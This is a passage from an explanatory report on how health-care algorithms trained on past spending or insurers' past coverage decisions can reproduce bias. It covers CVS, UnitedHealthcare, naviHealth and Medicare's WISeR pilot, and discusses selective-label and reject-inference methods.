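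The score had no detectable error on average because its errors canceled out. It underestimated illness in the subgroup with the sickest patients, which accounted for a third of the patient-years, and overestimated it elsewhere.

The audit also split the racial gap into two parts. First, Black patients were overrepresented in the sickest group, where the score underestimated illness for both races. Second, a gap remained between Black and White patients within that group. Correcting the predictions for all very sick patients might address the first part but would not remove the second. The 2019 comparison of average illness at equal scores could not separate the two. These results refine the original finding but do not replicate it, because the synthetic patients come from the same hospital.

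Evidence from other patients includes the manufacturer's own analysis and work on a national survey of medical spending. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) used simple methods to reduce bias in models trained on the survey. The methods narrowed the difference in health between the Black and White people whom the models placed in the top tenth.

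*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) examined seven prominent types of health algorithm and identified concerns about label bias in three. One was the care-management score. Another predicts how many years of life a person would gain from lung cancer screening, and it may give Black patients lower priority because their life expectancy is shorter for social reasons. The third predicts cardiovascular disease. Early versions counted only coronary heart disease, leaving out heart failure, which is more common among Black people.

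A newer set of cardiovascular equations, PREVENT, includes heart failure. But by one estimate, switching to it would make about 17 million US adults ineligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, and would affect a larger proportion of Black adults than White adults. The developers also removed race as an input and updated the equations to reflect falling risk in the population, so we can't tell from this total how much the new label contributed. The older equations overestimated risk for every racial group, so some of the people who lose eligibility may not have needed the drugs.

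Coots and colleagues warn against judging a score by the share of each group it selects. In a population they studied, 74% of Black people and 62% of White people had a lung cancer risk above the recommended screening threshold of 2%. To screen both groups at the same rate, doctors would have to turn away some Black people who would benefit. By the same reasoning, the increase from 17.7% to 46.5% is evidence of bias only because the additional Black patients were sicker than the White patients they replaced.

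An inaccurate score does not always do much harm. In one diabetes example, leaving out race made a model's predictions noticeably worse, but 94% of people would have received the same screening advice with or without it. Most of the other 6% were close to the threshold, where screening brings little benefit or harm. This example concerns a missing input rather than a bad label. Care management also differs from screening because places are limited, so small differences in rank can decide who gets help.

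Some scores are biased even though their labels seem sound. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* (2026) cites a study of 166,751 intensive care patients in which three severity scores overestimated the risk of death for Black and Hispanic patients. During a shortage, a hospital that gives priority to patients with better chances of survival could wrongly rank Black and Hispanic patients lower. In Modenesi and colleagues' exploratory audit of one of these scores, APACHE IVa, half of the stays fell into a low-risk group where predicted mortality was more than twice the actual rate. These scores predict death, which hospitals record reliably, so a substitute label is unlikely to explain the errors.

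Other audits have been reassuring. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* (2025) tested models that screen for transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease about five times as common among Black patients in the health system studied. It found a low risk of harm from bias. But Black patients are also more likely to be diagnosed late or not at all, so an audit that counted only diagnosed cases could miss some errors. According to TechTarget, a systematic review by Siddique and colleagues found that many clinical algorithms, including some that use race, reduce disparities.

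The 2019 result is therefore best read as a well-confirmed finding about scores that use cost to measure need, not as an estimate of bias in clinical scores generally. The later work does not show how many health systems have since changed their labels.

### From costs to denials

The care-management score is a real example of the problem described earlier, in which a model passes a fairness check based on its own label but misjudges need. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect this because they had diagnoses and test results to compare with spending. An insurer could repeat their three-label experiment by training three otherwise identical models, one each on first decisions, outcomes after appeal and independent re-reviews, and comparing which patients each model flags.

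The size of the effect does not carry over to models trained on denials, because costs and denials record different things. A patient's annual cost reflects all the care they received, so it is affected by missed appointments, distance from a clinic and doctors' choices. A denial is a refusal of something a doctor has already requested. People who rarely see a doctor have low costs, but they also have few requests for an insurer to deny. Those whose doctors do request something may be sicker than average and have stronger cases. A group whose needs look too small in cost data could therefore have a high, low or ordinary denial rate.

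The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation with a fixed number of places, in which each Black patient who gained a place replaced a healthier White patient. Prior authorization has no fixed number of approvals, so an insurer can reverse a wrongful denial without refusing anyone else.

Denials may already affect models trained on cost. If an insurer refuses a nursing-facility stay and the patient goes home instead, the patient's recorded spending that year may be more than $10,000 lower, at the average prices given earlier. A score trained on spending would rate similar patients as needing less care, even if denials were never used as labels. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure how much of the $1,801 gap, if any, came from refused requests.

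## What is known about the models that insurers trained on their own decisions?

The best-documented model of this kind belongs to CVS, one of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from internal documents that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained. For other companies' tools, public records usually cover what the tool does but not its training data.

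Insurers' use of models trained on their own past decisions is probably common. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* notes that AI has gained attention for learning from the outcomes of past claims and predicting coverage decisions from past patterns.

### How CVS built and tested its model

CVS sells Medicare Advantage plans through Aetna, which it acquired in 2018. In 2019 it began developing a model to predict the chance that its staff would approve a request for an inpatient stay. It trained the model on its own prior authorization requests from January 2017 to September 2018, using the decisions on those requests as labels, and tested it on requests from October 2018 to April 2019.

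CVS planned to approve the requests with the highest scores automatically and leave the rest to staff. If the model approved a request that staff thought CVS should have denied, the company counted a "mistake" and estimated the resulting medical cost.

CVS ran the test at two settings. "Maximize savings" approved a request only if the expected saving in staff time was greater than the expected medical cost of a mistake. "Maximize auto-approvals" went further and apparently kept approving requests until the savings and the costs were about equal. For Medicare Advantage, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found these results:

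| Setting | Mistake rate | Net result for CVS |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize savings | 1.5% | About $3.6 million saved |
| Maximize auto-approvals | 2.1% | More than $400,000 lost |

The test covered nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests, so a difference of 0.6 percentage points added more than $8 million in medical costs. The net result worsened by only about $4 million, so the additional approvals must have saved roughly $4 million in review costs, or about one dollar for every two that CVS would have spent on the additional care.

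The company focused on the first setting. It told the subcommittee that references to maximizing automatic approvals then appeared less often in its internal documents, but that it "continued to strive" to approve more cases automatically.

### Mistakes, by CVS's definition

CVS tested the model by comparing its decisions with those of the company's own staff. If the model approved a stay that a reviewer would have wrongly denied, the test counted the approval as a mistake and a financial loss.

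Nobody has re-reviewed these cases. The second setting produced just under 3,000 more mistakes than the first. If the inspector general's 13% error rate for denials applied to those additional mistakes, nearly 400 of them were stays that Medicare would have covered. This estimate is rough because the rate is an average across insurers and services, and the true number could be quite different.

The price of a stay is also an imperfect measure of what a mistake costs the insurer. Some patients who go home without the care they need appeal and win, and others return to the hospital, which the insurer also pays for.

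### Why the model has to be almost certain

A simple formula shows how the economics of automatic approval favor caution. Let *p* be the predicted probability that staff would approve a request, *s* the cost of the review that automation avoids, and *L* the medical cost of approving a request that staff would have denied. Automatic approval always saves *s*, and it costs *L* with probability 1 − *p*. It saves money on average when

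*s* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *s*/*L*

CVS's figures for 2022 can illustrate this. In October of that year, the company estimated that automating as many as 174,000 initial reviews of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 per review. It also estimated that 225,000 denials of inpatient admissions had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,100 per denial. The required probability is then

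*p* > 1 − 76/11,100 ≈ 0.993

For an insurer with these costs, approving one request that a reviewer would have denied costs as much as about 145 reviews. The insurer would therefore lose money, on average, by automatically approving any request with less than a 99.3% chance of being approved on review.

The Senate report does not give CVS's actual threshold, so this one is an illustration. The 2022 figures are averages for all of CVS's insurance business, three years after the test. Dividing the test's additional $8 million by its additional 3,000 mistakes gives a much lower cost of about $2,700 per mistake. A third estimate, for nursing facilities, uses the prices paid by traditional Medicare, which averaged about $14,650 for a stay in 2022 and $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. An insurer that paid similar prices could save about $12,700 by sending a patient home. The table keeps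 the cost of a review at $76.

| Assumed cost of a mistaken approval | Basis | Required chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| $2,700 | CVS's test, reported in 2019 | 97.2% |
| $11,100 | CVS's average saving per denial, 2022 | 99.3% |
| $12,700 | Nursing facility instead of home care, Medicare prices, 2022 | 99.4% |

When the threshold is this high, tiny differences in past reviewing can determine who waits. Suppose two hospitals send equally clear-cut requests, but reviewers have wrongly denied 0.5% of the first hospital's and 1% of the second's. The model gives the first hospital's requests a 99.5% chance of approval and the second's a 99.0% chance. At a threshold of 99.3%, all the first hospital's patients get an immediate answer, while all the second's have to wait for a reviewer.

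This follows from comparing a small saving in staff time with a large medical bill while leaving out the patient's interests, even if no one intends to ration care. If the insurer counted the harm of waiting as even $500 per request, the benefit of automatic approval would rise from $76 to $576, and the threshold would fall from 99.3% to 94.8%.

### Post-acute care

At the "Maximize savings" setting, CVS's model made mistakes on 0.5% of acute hospital admissions but 5.2% of post-acute admissions. A presentation the next month suggested automatically approving 12.2% of all inpatient requests in Medicare Advantage, but only 2.0% of requests for post-acute care. Staff would still have reviewed the other 98% of post-acute requests, so even patients whose requests they went on to approve would have had to wait.

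The 5.2% figure is surprisingly high, because a well-calibrated model that approved only requests with at least a 97% chance of approval would make mistakes on no more than 3% of them. CVS may have used a lower threshold, or the model may have overestimated how often staff would approve post-acute care. The second explanation is plausible because a single model covered all inpatient requests, and decisions about post-acute care may depend on details that matter less for a hospital admission. CVS had already listed a separate post-acute model as a "Key Priority".

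The difference between the two mistake rates does not show which denials were right. More of the post-acute requests may have been unjustified, or reviewers may have been stricter with an expensive service. The inspector general did find wrongful denials in post-acute care, where insurers told some patients who needed intensive therapy or skilled nursing that a cheaper setting would be enough.

### What CVS did with the model

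The documents do not show that this model caused anyone to lose care. CVS told the subcommittee that its tools could not issue final denials. Reviewers could see the tools' recommendations, but the company said it did not direct them to read the recommendations or base their decisions on them.

CVS also did not deploy the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities. The company says it had previously used such models to gather and analyze data, not to decide on admissions. The Senate investigation covered 2019 to 2022, so it did not examine approvals or denials after the launch.

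Past decisions affected how much automation patients encountered. By late 2022, CVS automatically approved 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for surgeries and other procedures, but only 11% of requests for facility admissions and longer stays. Some of these approvals came from a rules engine, which approves requests that meet fixed criteria and so does not have to learn from old decisions.

Insurers can also use past denials to decide which services need approval. A CVS strategy presentation from March 2019 described Project Moses, an automation plan that would focus reviews on procedure codes with a "significant" probability of denial. CVS introduced it in August 2020 for a limited number of procedures. Such a policy spares many patients a pointless review, but it also keeps procedures under review if reviewers have wrongly denied them in the past.

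In March 2022, CVS put aside a plan to reduce the number of prior authorizations because the company would have lost too much in savings. Between 2019 and 2022, the number of post-acute requests it reviewed rose by 57.5%, while enrollment rose by about 40%. Its denial rate for these requests was fairly stable, so it issued more denials without becoming much stricter.

CVS expected more from a different tool. In 2021 it hired a vendor, Post-Acute Analytics, to monitor patients in nursing facilities with AI and reduce spending on their stays. CVS first expected to save $10 million to $15 million over three years, then raised the forecast to $77.3 million within months. It ended the program in 2023. The Senate report does not describe the data used to build this tool, so the case is not evidence about models trained on denials.

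### UnitedHealthcare's authorization model

Denials rose in UnitedHealthcare's test in early 2021, which makes it more troubling in one respect. The model weighed each service's current denial rate, the potential for fraud, waste and abuse, and the money the company would save by not paying a reviewer.

In April 2021, a company committee learned that early testing had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate". According to the minutes, the increase came from reviewers finding evidence against a request that the original review had missed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that clinicians still made the denials, but those who used the technology denied more requests. The next month, some members worried about the cost of sending more cases to staff. The committee tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether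 some cases should go to staff instead of being decided automatically.

The company's explanation could be correct. Reviewers working quickly through long medical records will miss things, and a tool that finds a real reason to refuse a risky or useless procedure is working as it should. But the explanation covers only missed reasons to deny requests, and reviewers presumably also miss evidence in favor of them. A fair test would count both kinds of error and ask outside clinicians to judge the additional denials without knowing whether the tool had been involved. The Senate report does not give the size of the increase or the number of cases.

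Mello and colleagues warn that when an AI tool assembles the evidence or writes a summary, reviewers may begin with an idea of the "right" answer. Members of UnitedHealthcare's committee raised a similar concern, asking whether a second tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, might introduce bias. The tool pointed clinicians to relevant parts of a patient's records and cut review times by six to ten minutes. The members were told that the doctor or nurse was responsible for checking the evidence, which is a sensible rule but doesn't show whether the tool biases reviewers.

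Because the authorization model uses denial rates, it could perpetuate past practice whether or not the original denials were justified. Staff keep reviewing services with high denial rates and keep denying requests for them, so the rates stay high. Once the company approves a service automatically, its denial rate falls to zero, which makes the model even less likely to select it for review.

The available documents do not establish that this test contributed to the later rise in UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denials, though the Senate investigators point out how close together the two were. The documents describe the model as sorting medical procedures and do not show that it handled requests for post-acute care. The company was also transferring that work to naviHealth, which had its own algorithm.

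### nH Predict and its "similar patients"

Optum, a sister company of UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how much post-acute care a patient will need. In one 2019 case, it projected that a nursing-facility patient would need 16.6 days, based on the experience of "similar patients". According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day.

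naviHealth appears to have trained its tool on records of earlier patients' stays rather than on past approvals and denials. Outsiders do not know which patients those were, who insured them, or how the developers handled stays that ended because funding ran out.

That last detail is important because a length of stay can reflect a coverage decision. Suppose 100 similar patients each need 20 days in a facility, but their insurer stops paying for half of them after 14 days, and those patients go home. The average recorded stay is 17 days. If the insurer then limits new patients to 17 days, none will stay longer and some will leave earlier, so a model trained on the new records would predict an even shorter stay, although the patients' needs had not changed.

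Medicare's charges after day 20 could have a similar effect, because some patients may leave when they can no longer afford to stay. A developer can reduce the problem by marking stays that ended for financial reasons as incomplete, so the model treats their recorded lengths as minimums. Nobody has shown publicly whether naviHealth did this, or whether the problem affected its predictions.

How the company used nH Predict is also in dispute. Notes in a January 2022 presentation describe a naviHealth coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement" while the patient was still in the hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they implied that the algorithm made prior authorization decisions about admissions. The investigators could not establish who had written them. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities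 rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, naviHealth's first full year of managing these requests. The timing suggests that the algorithm may have contributed to the increase, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures.

More evidence may come from *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit that patients and their families filed in federal court in Minnesota in 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment to refuse post-acute care. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of their claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. In 2026, the court issued orders about the internal documents that UnitedHealth must hand over. Those orders do not decide whether the algorithm caused wrongful denials. If the documents include the tool's technical records, they could answer the question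 about its training data.

### Medicare's own pilot

In January 2026, CMS began a six-state pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The pilot introduced prior authorization for 13 services in traditional Medicare, including steroid injections for back pain. CMS hired six technology companies to review the requests with the help of AI. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that the administration considers these services prone to fraud or misuse.

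The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records about the program. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) announced the release of about 1,000 pages in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) added more than 800 in October. The records include contracts, status reports and applications from 66 companies, including the six winners. Even so, EFF says on its page about the case that little is known about how the algorithms work, "including what training data they rely on".

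Humata Health, the vendor that reviews requests in Oklahoma, outlines its method in a set of slides titled *A 2026 Roadmap for Collaborative AI*. The company first turns Medicare's written coverage policies into a list of criteria, which clinicians check. The next step is "AI training with cases (approvals and denials)", followed by a comparison with human reviewers' decisions. The slides do not identify whose approvals and denials these were. The cases could be an insurer's old decisions, or examples that Humata's clinicians prepared for the purpose. A model could learn to apply the policy correctly from a careful set of examples, but from an insurer's archive it could also learn the habits described earlier.

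Humata's system approves some requests automatically and sends the rest to nurses and doctors at the insurer Highmark. Humata reports that its AI approved 88% of the requests it should have approved, while the other 12% had to wait for a person. CVS's test focused instead on requests that were approved but should have been denied. Humata's slides give no figure for this kind of error.

The human reviewers may also not be independent of the model. Before deciding, they read a cover sheet with the AI's summary of the records and its recommended answer, and the slides tell them to "focus on the criteria not met". Highmark adds that its nurses and medical directors are increasingly open to feedback on their reviews that is based partly on Humata's model. If Humata then checks the model against their decisions, the two may agree partly because the model influenced the reviewers. Mello and colleagues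 describe a related risk that an AI tool will get worse when staff fail to correct its errors, because it learns from the outputs they accept.

Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the pilot's vendors earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. As safeguards, a clinician must review every denial, and a vendor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. Vendors with poor quality scores also receive less, but EFF found that the reduction is only 5% to 10%. A denial later used as a training label may therefore reflect the vendor's financial incentive as well as Medicare's rules.

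Some of the approvals may be even less informative. A month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until it was. If it did, Ohio's data from before real reviews began would contain requests labeled "approved" that nobody had assessed. Those labels would have no connection to medical need, and an engineer who later exported the data would need a note about the software's history to know this.

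In Washington State, by contrast, Virtix Health denied more requests than it approved during the first three months. Hanson reports that CMS wrote to the company in March about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether it was following the program's guidance. CMS also sent letters to three other vendors about problems such as backlogs and missing decision letters. The letters do not show that patients lost care they needed. A high denial rate is also hard to interpret in a program that targets doubtful services.

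The pilot also uses past decisions to exempt providers from review. From July 2026, according to Humata Health, providers could qualify if at least 90% of their earlier requests across the 13 services had been successful. A clinic whose requests went to a strict reviewer or a poorly tuned model in its first six months could miss the exemption.

### A formula that a court examined

A decade ago, outsiders did learn how one government program had built its formula. Idaho's Medicaid program, which provides public insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, used a formula to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. After some of these budgets fell sharply, recipients sued. The state initially refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, but the lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, forced it to do so.

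Idaho fitted the formula to past spending, using facts about each person to predict the cost of their care. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, the state first discarded about two-thirds of its records because of errors. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable and that the state had violated participants' right to due process, partly because they had no adequate way to challenge their budgets.

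The label here was spending, as in the care-management score, rather than denials, but the formula could still reproduce past rationing in much the same way. If a man needed $50,000 of care a year but his earlier budget stopped at $40,000, his record shows $40,000 of spending, and the formula learns to treat that amount as what people like him need. The judge did not find that this had happened. The ruling rested on poor data and unfair procedures, so it is better evidence of how carelessly an agency can build such a formula than of how much past rationing the formula reproduced.

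### Do insurers deny more care when they use AI?

Surveys show that insurers use AI widely, but not what effect it has. In the 2024 National Association of Insurance Commissioners survey of 93 large health insurers in 16 states, 84% used AI for some operational purpose and 56% used it for utilization management, broadly defined. Mello and colleagues add that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI. Many do not document their models' accuracy or test them for bias. One large insurer has about 1,000 AI tools, which the team thinks is too many for meaningful oversight.

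The same team discusses the problem at greater length in a January 2026 article in *Health Affairs*. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) summarizes the article and says that algorithms trained on past coverage decisions "will lock in" the flaws in those decisions. The team's policy brief says only that such training "can" reinforce them. The brief's claim is better supported, because the invented example of groups A and B showed that a model can reproduce reviewers' errors, enlarge them or remove them, depending on its features and on how the insurer uses its scores.

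The article also describes benefits. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of requests between 2019 and 2023, so a tool that approved the clear cases at once could spare many patients a delay. Mello complains that insurers accuse critics of vilifying them unfairly but have not released the data that would support their claims about AI's benefits. Stanford Health Policy notes that no public data show whether using AI in insurance improves or worsens outcomes.

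There still appears to be no published study comparing denials of similar requests with and without AI. UnitedHealthcare's internal test came closest, but the public knows only that denials went up. WISeR will generate far more data, but CMS introduced prior authorization and AI at the same time, so comparing the six pilot states with the rest of the country would measure their combined effect.

In a better design, an insurer would randomly assign incoming requests to be reviewed with or without the model's help. Independent clinicians could then re-review a sample of approvals and denials from each group. An insurer that already uses such a model has the requests, reviewers and software needed to do this.

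## What can be learned from requests that were denied?

If an insurer denies a nursing-facility stay and the patient goes home, nobody can observe how she would have recovered in the facility, so her record cannot show whether the denial was wrong. Appeals supply some of the missing information, but only for the small share of denials that someone contests.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Selective labels are outcomes that can be seen only in cases that an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates them with bail. A court learns whether a defendant will skip a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Researchers can therefore check a model's predictions only on released defendants, who may differ from jailed ones in ways that the judge noticed but nobody recorded. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans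 make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the model is supposed to improve.

A model trained on an insurer's past decisions has a label for every request, because every request was either approved or denied. Information is missing when the insurer tries to check those decisions against patients' health, and more is missing than in bail cases. A released defendant's behavior shows fairly directly whether the release was a mistake, but a patient who recovers after an approved stay might have recovered just as well at home, so even approvals don't show whether patients needed the care. To estimate the benefit of a service, the insurer has to compare patients who received it with similar patients who did not, and assume that reviewers didn't decide who received it based on something missing from the data.

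Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between decision makers to solve part of the problem, with a method they call contraction. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, who leaves the fewest outcomes unknown. The method ranks these defendants by the model's predicted risk and counts the riskiest as jailed until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. If the remaining defendants skip court less often than those the stricter judge released, the model has done better. The comparison is fair only if the judges received similar cases.

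Insurers' reviewers also differ in strictness, as Humana's four-to-three vote showed. An insurer that assigned requests to reviewers at random could compare the later health of patients who got lenient reviewers with that of patients who got strict ones. It would learn about requests on which reviewers disagree, but not about those that every reviewer denies.

### How lenders handle rejected applicants

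Lenders have a similar problem because they never see whether rejected applicants would have repaid. They call attempts to estimate this "reject inference." *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyzes applications to the US lender LendingClub from 2012. In the dataset, the company made 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications. About 16% of the loans ended in default. Had all applicants received loans, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2%, if every rejected applicant repaid, to 89%, if every one defaulted.

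Lenders narrow this range by making assumptions. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes several approaches. A lender can give more weight to borrowers who resemble rejected applicants, or use its existing model to predict how rejected applicants would have behaved and train on those predictions. It can also assume that rejected applicants would default more often than borrowers with the same score, by a margin an analyst chooses.

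Weighting works only if the recorded features explain whom the lender rejected. It fails if staff overrule the score because of something outside the data, such as a court judgment against the applicant. It also fails when there are no similar borrowers to weight. LendingClub made no loans to the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision makers knew. An insurer that always denies a certain service would likewise have no treated patients to learn from.

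Kozodoi and colleagues had the unusual advantage of a sample of loans that a lender had approved at random. In tests on these loans, reject inference improved the models only modestly. Better evaluation helped more, raising profits by about 8% when the team accounted for the missing outcomes in deciding how many applicants to accept. They also found that testing a model only on accepted applicants, as most earlier studies had done, gives misleading results.

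Specialists still disagree about whether reject inference is worth doing. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some attribute any benefit to chance, while others think it can produce moderate gains. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyzes data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants. Of those accepted, 169 defaulted. The paper concludes that the data cannot identify the quantity the correction is meant to fix.

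The same paper reports a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise a model's accuracy while sharply lowering its recall, the share of defaulters it identifies. This can happen because defaults are rare. At the German bank, a model that predicted everyone would repay would have been right about 96% of borrowers and identified no defaulters.

Lenders can sometimes buy credit-bureau data on rejected applicants, although *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that this is unrealistic for some lenders. Health insurers have the advantage that patients usually stay with them after a denial, so the insurer's records may show a later emergency visit or a new diagnosis. These records show what happened without the service, but the insurer still has to estimate what would have happened with it.

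### How much appeals can reveal

Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the 4.1 million prior authorization denials that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2024. Insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, according to KFF. For 2025, KFF puts the reversal rate at 67%. The drop may not be real, because the newer figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers. Insurers also did not have to report how many appeals they received, so the 2025 data do not show what share of denials people appealed.

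It is possible to calculate how much these figures reveal about all denials. Suppose for now that insurers reverse every wrong denial that someone appeals, and no others. Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal, *v* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the unknown share of wrong denials among those nobody appealed. The share of all denials that were wrong is then

*W* = *a* × *v* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

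If people appeal 10% of denials and win 82% of those appeals, the first term is 8.2%. The other 90% of denials could all have been right (*u* = 0) or all wrong (*u* = 1), so *W* could be anywhere from 8.2% to 98.2%. The width of this range is always 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed, so a higher success rate moves the range up without narrowing it.

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Possible share of wrong denials |
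|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 1% to 99% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance trips, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5% to 86% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1% to 99% |

The inspector general's estimate from June 2019, that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, is near the bottom of the range. People appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials that year. Even if nobody had appealed the denials that the inspector general faulted, they would have made up only about 14% of unappealed denials. It would therefore be a serious mistake to infer from the success of appeals that about 80% of all denials are wrong.

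The assumption behind the calculation is also doubtful. Insurers may reverse a reasonable denial once the provider supplies a missing document, and they can uphold a wrong one. Without the assumption, appeal results alone put no limits on the share of denials that were wrong.

How often insurers reverse their own denials may depend partly on whether failed appeals automatically go to outside review. KFF notes that Medicare Advantage has this automatic review but Medicaid and marketplace plans do not, and that in 2025 Medicaid plans reversed 47% of appealed denials and marketplace plans reversed 43%. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to check their denials more closely. If so, insurers might uphold a denial in one program that they would reverse in another.

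### Who appeals?

KFF reports appeals by insurer and, for traditional Medicare, by type of service, but its figures do not describe the patients. In 2024, patients and providers appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS. The gap between ambulance trips, which were appealed more often, and medical equipment is similarly large. Money may explain part of it, since a single ambulance authorization can cover many trips, while an equipment supplier may lose only one sale. Equipment appeals succeeded more than twice as often as ambulance appeals. People may have appealed only the strongest equipment cases, or many of the equipment denials that nobody appealed might also have been overturned.

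Patients with more help, such as a persistent doctor or a relative with free time, probably appeal more often. If so, their records get corrected on appeal more often, which could look like a difference in medical need.

### When only some patients get tested

Denying a test creates another kind of gap, because a patient who is never scanned may never be diagnosed. If 10% of people in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors test 80% of the sick people in one group and 40% in the other, the records will show rates of 8% and 4%. A model that treats untested people as healthy will learn that the second group needs less care. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) cites earlier research by Chang and colleagues showing that differences in testing can bias labels in this way.

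A study by Schubert and colleagues shows that leaving out untested patients can do more harm than the loss of data alone. It uses electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from a US hospital's emergency department. Doctors sent some patients for catheterization, an invasive test that shows blocked arteries. The dataset includes 2,437 visits that led to catheterization and 65,854 with neither catheterization nor a stress test. The team trained three models on the catheterized patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days.

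The models worked fairly well on other catheterized patients, with AUCs from 0.740 to 0.770. Among the untested patients, the models' scores predicted major cardiac events in the following 30 days worse than guessing, with AUCs from 0.381 to 0.478. Patients whom the models rated as safer tended to have more of these events.

Doctors' choice of whom to test can produce this reversal. They usually send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterization only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among catheterized patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with serious disease. A model may learn to treat it as a warning, even though it is usually a good sign in patients who were not catheterized.

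A second experiment supports this explanation. The team trained separate models for different heart conditions on 19,955 ECGs from Chongqing, China. Models for three types of heart attack still worked in the untested US patients, with AUCs from 0.680 to 0.709. A model for unstable angina, which can occur without any changes on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Among the tenth of patients it rated most at risk, 5.7% had a major cardiac event, compared with 34.3% of the tenth it rated safest. These events are an imperfect sign of missed heart disease, because they can have other causes.

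Insurers could get a similar reversal if reviewers read clinical notes that are missing from the model's data. Suppose that care would help the patient in 60% of requests with strong diagnosis codes and 20% of requests with weak ones. Reviewers approve every strong-code request. They use the notes to approve 90% of the weak-code requests that would help and 10% of those that would not, so out of 100 weak-code requests they approve 18 that would help and 8 that would not. If the insurer could find out which approved patients benefited and trained a model on them, the model would predict that care requested with weak codes helps 69% of the time, compared with 60% for strong codes.

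### Estimating what happened out of sight

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) presents a way to estimate a model's error in a new hospital before anyone uses the model there. The method accounts for the fact that the original hospital has outcomes only for patients whom doctors chose to test, and that the new hospital has different patients.

The method works mainly by weighting the tested patients. If doctors test one in four patients of a certain kind, each tested patient counts as four. If such patients are twice as common at the new hospital, each counts as eight. The method also predicts how large the model's errors will be for each kind of patient, and combines these predictions with the weights so that moderate mistakes in either affect the result less.

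Ulichney and Coston tested this method on records from a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions. When they simulated the outcomes, so that they knew the right answer, their estimates were the least biased at all three hospitals whose patients differed from the original hospital's. They also tried it on four conditions that doctors detect with laboratory tests. For two of these conditions, the model's error on the tested patients was well below the new estimates at some hospitals, though nobody knows the true error there.

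The method requires records of everything that affected both testing and the outcome. When the researchers simulated an unrecorded factor that affected both, all the methods they compared became increasingly biased. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of being tested. An insurer would therefore need data on whatever its reviewers saw in the notes, and at least a few approvals for every kind of request.

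Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after their hearts had stopped. Nobody could know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered, because doctors had withdrawn life support (867 patients) or a further crisis, such as organ failure, had cut recovery short (the rest). Researchers once commonly counted such patients as not recovering. A model trained that way mostly learns when doctors stop treatment, much as a model trained on denials learns when insurers refuse to pay.

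In an earlier study, three to five experts had reviewed each of the 1,429 cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues trained some models only on known outcomes and others on the experts' estimates as well:

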